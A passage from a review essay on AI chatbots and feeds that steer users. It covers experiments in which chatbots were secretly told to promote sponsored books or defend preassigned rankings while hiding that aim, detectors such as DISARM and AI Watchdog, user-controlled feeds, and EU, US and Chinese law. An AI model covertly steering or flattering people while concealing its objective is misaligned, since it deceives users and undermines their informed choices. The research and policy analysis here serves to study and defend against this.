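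People can also sense an influence and go along with it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people with investing experience rank three unnamed drug companies as investments, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot a ranking, which it defended as its own judgement. With half of the participants, it linked its arguments to personal facts such as their job, age or income. Of this half, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others.

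People whose chatbot tailored its arguments to their circumstances noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.39 among people whose chatbot did not. They also felt more influenced (5.20 compared with 4.46), although they did not find the chatbot more trustworthy or intelligent. Nobody had told them that its ranking was assigned in advance, so they recognised the influence but not the aim. The chatbot used their circumstances to defend whichever ranking it had been assigned, not to find one that suited them.

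The tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in the chatbot's top choice, so it may have changed their rankings more than it would change what they bought. Rahman and colleagues also asked about influence only after the second ranking, when someone who had just switched to the chatbot's order could easily work out that it had influenced her. Her answer doesn't show whether noticing the influence during the conversation would have protected her. The warnings in the bookshop and fracking experiments are better tests, because researchers decided who received them, and neither clearly helped.

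### Whether silence means that people didn't notice

In all these experiments, people could see the rankings, recommendations and suggestions that steered them. They might not have noticed the aim or the effect, and the researchers asked about these in different ways.

| Experiment | What researchers asked about | Answers that suggested awareness | Kind of unawareness tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop, persuading chatbot | Any bias or steering | 22.3% | Undisclosed aim |
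| Bookshop, chatbot that hid its aim | Any bias or steering | 14.6% | Undisclosed aim |
| Search rankings in India | Anything that bothered people | 0.5% | Undisclosed aim |
| Writing about social media | Whether suggestions were balanced | 10% or 30% | Undisclosed aim |
| Writing about social media | Whether the assistant changed their argument | 34% or 20% | Unrecognised influence |
| Writing about tests, fracking and other issues | Both balance and influence | A minority for each | Both |
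| AI summaries of reviews | Which source was more helpful | 15.6% chose the summary over the reviews | Unrecognised influence, indirectly |
| Stock rankings with tailoring | How much the chatbot influenced them | 5.20 out of 7 | Unrecognised influence |

People who don't report bias may still have noticed something. In the bookshop with labels, participants were warned and could see the word "Sponsored", but their detection score was only 35.1 per cent. Most of them must have seen the labels. They may not have considered openly labelled promotion to be bias, or connected it with the chatbot's advice. Someone who recognised an unlabelled sales pitch but considered it normal would also report no bias.

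Even so, the persuading chatbot must have steered some people who didn't report it. Compared with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, it led at least 34.4 more people in 100 to a sponsored book, and only 22.3 in 100 reported bias. Even if every one of those reports came from someone it had steered, that leaves:

34.4 − 22.3 ≈ 12 people in 100

The real number is probably higher, because some people who reported bias had not followed the chatbot's advice. The same calculation gives no minimum for the version that hid its aim, because that version steered an extra 13.9 people in 100, fewer than the 14.6 in 100 who reported bias. It very probably steered some people who reported nothing, but these totals alone can't prove it.

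A better test would ask everyone to identify the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues gave a zero to anyone who reported no bias, without asking them to guess. In the gambling game with four decks, specific questions showed that people knew more than they had volunteered. The same could happen here if researchers paid people for each sponsored book they picked out. If those who had reported no bias did no better than chance, that would be much stronger evidence that they hadn't noticed.

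## Protections: disclosure, user control and law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. This does little to protect readers like those in the bookshop experiment, who knew they were talking to a chatbot but didn't know it was trying to sell them something.

### Telling people what a chatbot is after

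*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that kind of label on 1,500 adults in the UK a week before the rule took effect. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue, following the instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. People's views moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98 per cent of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label added almost no new information.

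A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their views moved 6.3 points, so revealing the aim halved the effect. The remaining effect isn't necessarily a failure, since some of the arguments may have been good reasons for people to change their minds.

For a flattering chatbot, disclosure means warning users about a tendency rather than revealing a secret aim. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a flattering version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair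 the relationship.

That result is less conclusive than it sounds. The researchers had planned to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For how far people felt in the right, the margins of error for the two flattery warnings reached 0.19 and 0.20, so an improvement of that size could not be ruled out. Everyone also talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much its flattery influenced people and thus how much influence a warning could have removed.

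### Warnings during the conversation

DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues first tried out in interviews, warns people about manipulation while they are talking to a chatbot. In the main test, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and gave the hidden motive it might serve. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards what the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with it.

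This is a large effect, but DISARM had access to the chatbot's plans. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the tags came from that choice. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to publish such a plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model agreed with them little better than chance. The test also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the notice would put people off good advice too.

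People challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages, even though they could see the tags. They were far more likely to dispute its claims or ask for something more specific.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads only the conversation. It runs separately from the chatbot and appears beside it as a cartoon dog that barks at suspicious replies. The researchers had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer ten of their choices. For example, it praised one hotel over a cheaper, better-rated one nearby.

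| Help that people received | Steered choices they went along with | Manipulative replies they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the time, which they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning at the time, which they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning produced a statistically significant fall in compliance. In that group, 13 per cent chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the people who had no help. The researchers had expected the compulsory written answer to work best. But 30 people per group is too few to rank the four kinds of help reliably.

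The people who could dismiss the warning resisted the steering more than the control group did, but they flagged hardly any more replies and afterwards rated manipulation as no more present. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. They may be right, but flagging is a poor measure of recognition here. Participants had to click a small icon for no reward, and someone who had just dismissed a warning about brand bias had little reason to report the same reply as well. The ratings are harder to discount, though perhaps people who had resisted the steering felt there was less of it.

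The detector also made mistakes. In this group, it gave about 13 warnings per person, about four of them for replies that the researchers had scripted as neutral. People may therefore have become warier of all the chatbot's suggestions without getting better at telling steering from help.

### What openness costs an honest campaign

Warnings can hurt persuaders who have done nothing wrong. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might likewise lose half of the chatbot's effect by being open about it.

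The experiment probably overstates that drawback, because the notice also revealed that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal, and an honest campaign would have no reason to give such orders. But the notice works only if the campaign reports its instructions truthfully, and a dishonest campaign could publish harmless instructions in place of the real ones. The researchers therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

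### Letting people set the objective

Disclosure does not change a system's objective. Chollet wanted people to see what their feed was optimising for and to set its goals themselves. The summary on Chollet's website urges developers to give AI to users "as a tool to gain greater agency over their circumstances". Helbing and his co-authors ended their Scientific American article with ten principles, including decentralised information systems and "user-controlled information filters". They argued that nobody can determine the best goal for a whole society, so it is safer to let people pursue different goals.

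Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, has built much of this. Outsiders can write and host their own feeds for it. As *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains, when a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. She can pin several feeds and swipe between them. This means no single company controls the ranking, but whoever runs a feed can have their own objective, and she has to trust what they say it is.

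Bluesky had about 40 million accounts in late 2025, a tiny fraction of Facebook's number. There are few published figures on how many people use comparable controls on the largest platforms.

Other systems let people describe what they want in words. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which items would suit a request such as "respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", then added that judgement to the score a recommender already calculates, alongside predicted clicks and likes. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and used the recommendations no less, though the sample was far too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement.

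*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a trial in which people on a live service gave less negative feedback about their feed when they could adjust it through conversation. Offering ready-made prompts increased clicks but did not improve the feed by itself.

A good feed is also hard to describe. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, found that people overlooked gaps in their own written descriptions of a Bluesky feed, and preferred feeds built from an interview that drew out what they had missed. *PILOT* (2025), which also tested controls on Bluesky, found that people used quick reactions while browsing and written rules when they wanted to be precise. Bolder ideas are still only proposals. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests a daily vote on what a feed should favour, such as local news.

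A user control is useless if it doesn't change what the feed recommends. Loupia (2026), in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos to someone who has pressed "Not interested" under one. A control can also come too late, as when switching off X's algorithm did not reverse its effect on opinions. And some people will choose a system that influences them, as many did with the flattering chatbot.

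Giving up personalisation altogether would have drawbacks. In the 2020 election experiments, chronological feeds showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. People may also prefer personalisation by default. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) cites as evidence that they clicked on 65.4 per cent of personalised recommendations and 62.1 per cent of more varied ones, though clicks alone can't establish a preference, as the smart pantry shows. Letting people switch personalisation off avoids imposing these drawbacks on those who want to keep it.

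### What Article 5 of the AI Act bans

The EU has gone further than disclosure and banned some kinds of steering outright. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
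2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so courts may read the Act differently.

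If a real European bookshop used the chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to promote sponsored books without letting readers notice, it would clearly meet the first condition.

The second is fairly easy too. The shop's own instructions show a design for covert steering, which makes the technique purposefully manipulative. A regulator therefore wouldn't need to show that it is also subliminal, which would be harder because readers see every word. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises this difficulty about chatbots in general. The guidelines, however, use "subliminal" more broadly than usual. Their examples include "misdirection", drawing attention to some things so that people overlook others, and the chatbot's longer descriptions of sponsored books might qualify.

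Without such instructions, the word "purposefully" could be an obstacle to applying the ban. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads it as requiring absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, and *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the word attributes intent to a statistical process. The guidelines largely answer the first criticism because they cover a system that has learned manipulation from its training data or from users' approval, even if nobody intended it. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could therefore fall under the ban if a company released it. The guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation, but only if the company has taken suitable precautions.

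The third condition is harder. In the experiment, covert persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 26.8 to 40.7 per cent. If it put nobody off a sponsored book, it accounts for this share of the sponsored choices:

(40.7 − 26.8) ÷ 40.7 ≈ 34 per cent

So about a third of those readers would have chosen differently, but nobody can tell which ones. The guidelines don't require a regulator to identify them. The test is whether the technique is likely to distort the decision of an average person, a concept taken from consumer law.

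The regulator would still have to argue that a shift of 14 points reflects an appreciable impairment rather than a "minor influence". A good human bookseller might sway as many customers, and the guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, which they distinguish from manipulation mainly by its openness. Outside an experiment, the regulator would also lack the 26.8 per cent baseline, unless the shop had tested a version that did not persuade and handed over the results.

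The case almost certainly fails on the fourth condition, significant harm. A reader steered to a sponsored novel loses a few euros at most, and the sponsored books were no worse than the others. The number of people affected counts towards significant harm, but under the guidelines the effect on each individual must also be material, so trivial losses would not be enough even if a million people had them.

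The result could be different if the same chatbot sold expensive loans to people in debt. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines exclude loneliness from that list, which matters for companion apps, but exploiting it can still fall under the first ban.

Psychological harm is especially hard to prove. It may build up slowly, and the company isn't responsible for distress caused by other events in a user's life that it could not have foreseen. Showing that months of conversation with a chatbot made someone depressed would require knowing how that person would have been without the chatbot.

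The bookshop could still be breaking ordinary consumer law. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading conduct that is likely to change an average customer's purchasing decision. It doesn't require significant harm, so it is the more useful law against covert selling of cheap goods.

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, comes closer to Chollet's proposal. It requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and it requires the largest ones to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest platforms must also assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

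The European Commission used those two articles against TikTok in 2026. In February, it preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the feed itself on 6 November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The November findings concern repeated recommendations of videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who have watched similar ones.

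Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials called the November findings EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The findings are not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

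This approach avoids much of the difficulty with Article 5 of the AI Act. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or to act on it, not that the feed changed any particular teenager's decision. A company that had never measured its users' well-being would find it hard to argue that it had assessed the risk properly.

A duty to reduce risk is weak because it doesn't specify what engineers must build. TikTok could add another reminder to take a break and argue that this is enough. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants binding design rules for that reason.

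### Companion chatbots and addictive design elsewhere

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The reminder that the chatbot is AI probably achieves little, since a banner saying so had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The prompt to take a break at least interrupts the conversation. A New York bill, S9051B, would instead change the product itself by prohibiting companion features considered unsafe for minors.

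China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require services to let people switch off personalised recommendations, and forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. These would require services to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when they show signs of dependence. The same month, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks. Regulators there don't need to prove that a feature is addictive to enforce the ban, but it doesn't change the feeds that everyone else sees.

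In the United States, lawsuits have produced the largest penalties. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a test case about addictive design and awarded a young woman $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Meta later settled with 29 states for $17 billion. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several families' claims over harm to their children, including suicides.

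These outcomes give companies a strong reason to change their designs, but they are weak evidence of how much the designs changed people. A civil jury decides whether the company was more likely than not at fault for harm to one person, without seeing what would have happened to that person on a different feed. A settlement usually ends the case before a jury decides the question of fault.

### The free-speech objection

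Companies argue that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the US Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely agreed about feeds that reflect a platform's own standards for content. It explicitly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that defends its feed as the neutral result of what people click on therefore weakens its claim that the feed is speech.

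In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of a California law on addictive feeds for minors stand, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. In an early ruling in a case against Character.AI that year, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before a higher court could rule on the question.

The objection is stronger against laws that restrict what a chatbot may argue. Officials with the power to punish "manipulative" political messages would be tempted to use it mostly against their opponents. A campaign required to reveal its chatbot's instructions could still make any argument it likes, although American courts also limit what the government can force people to disclose.
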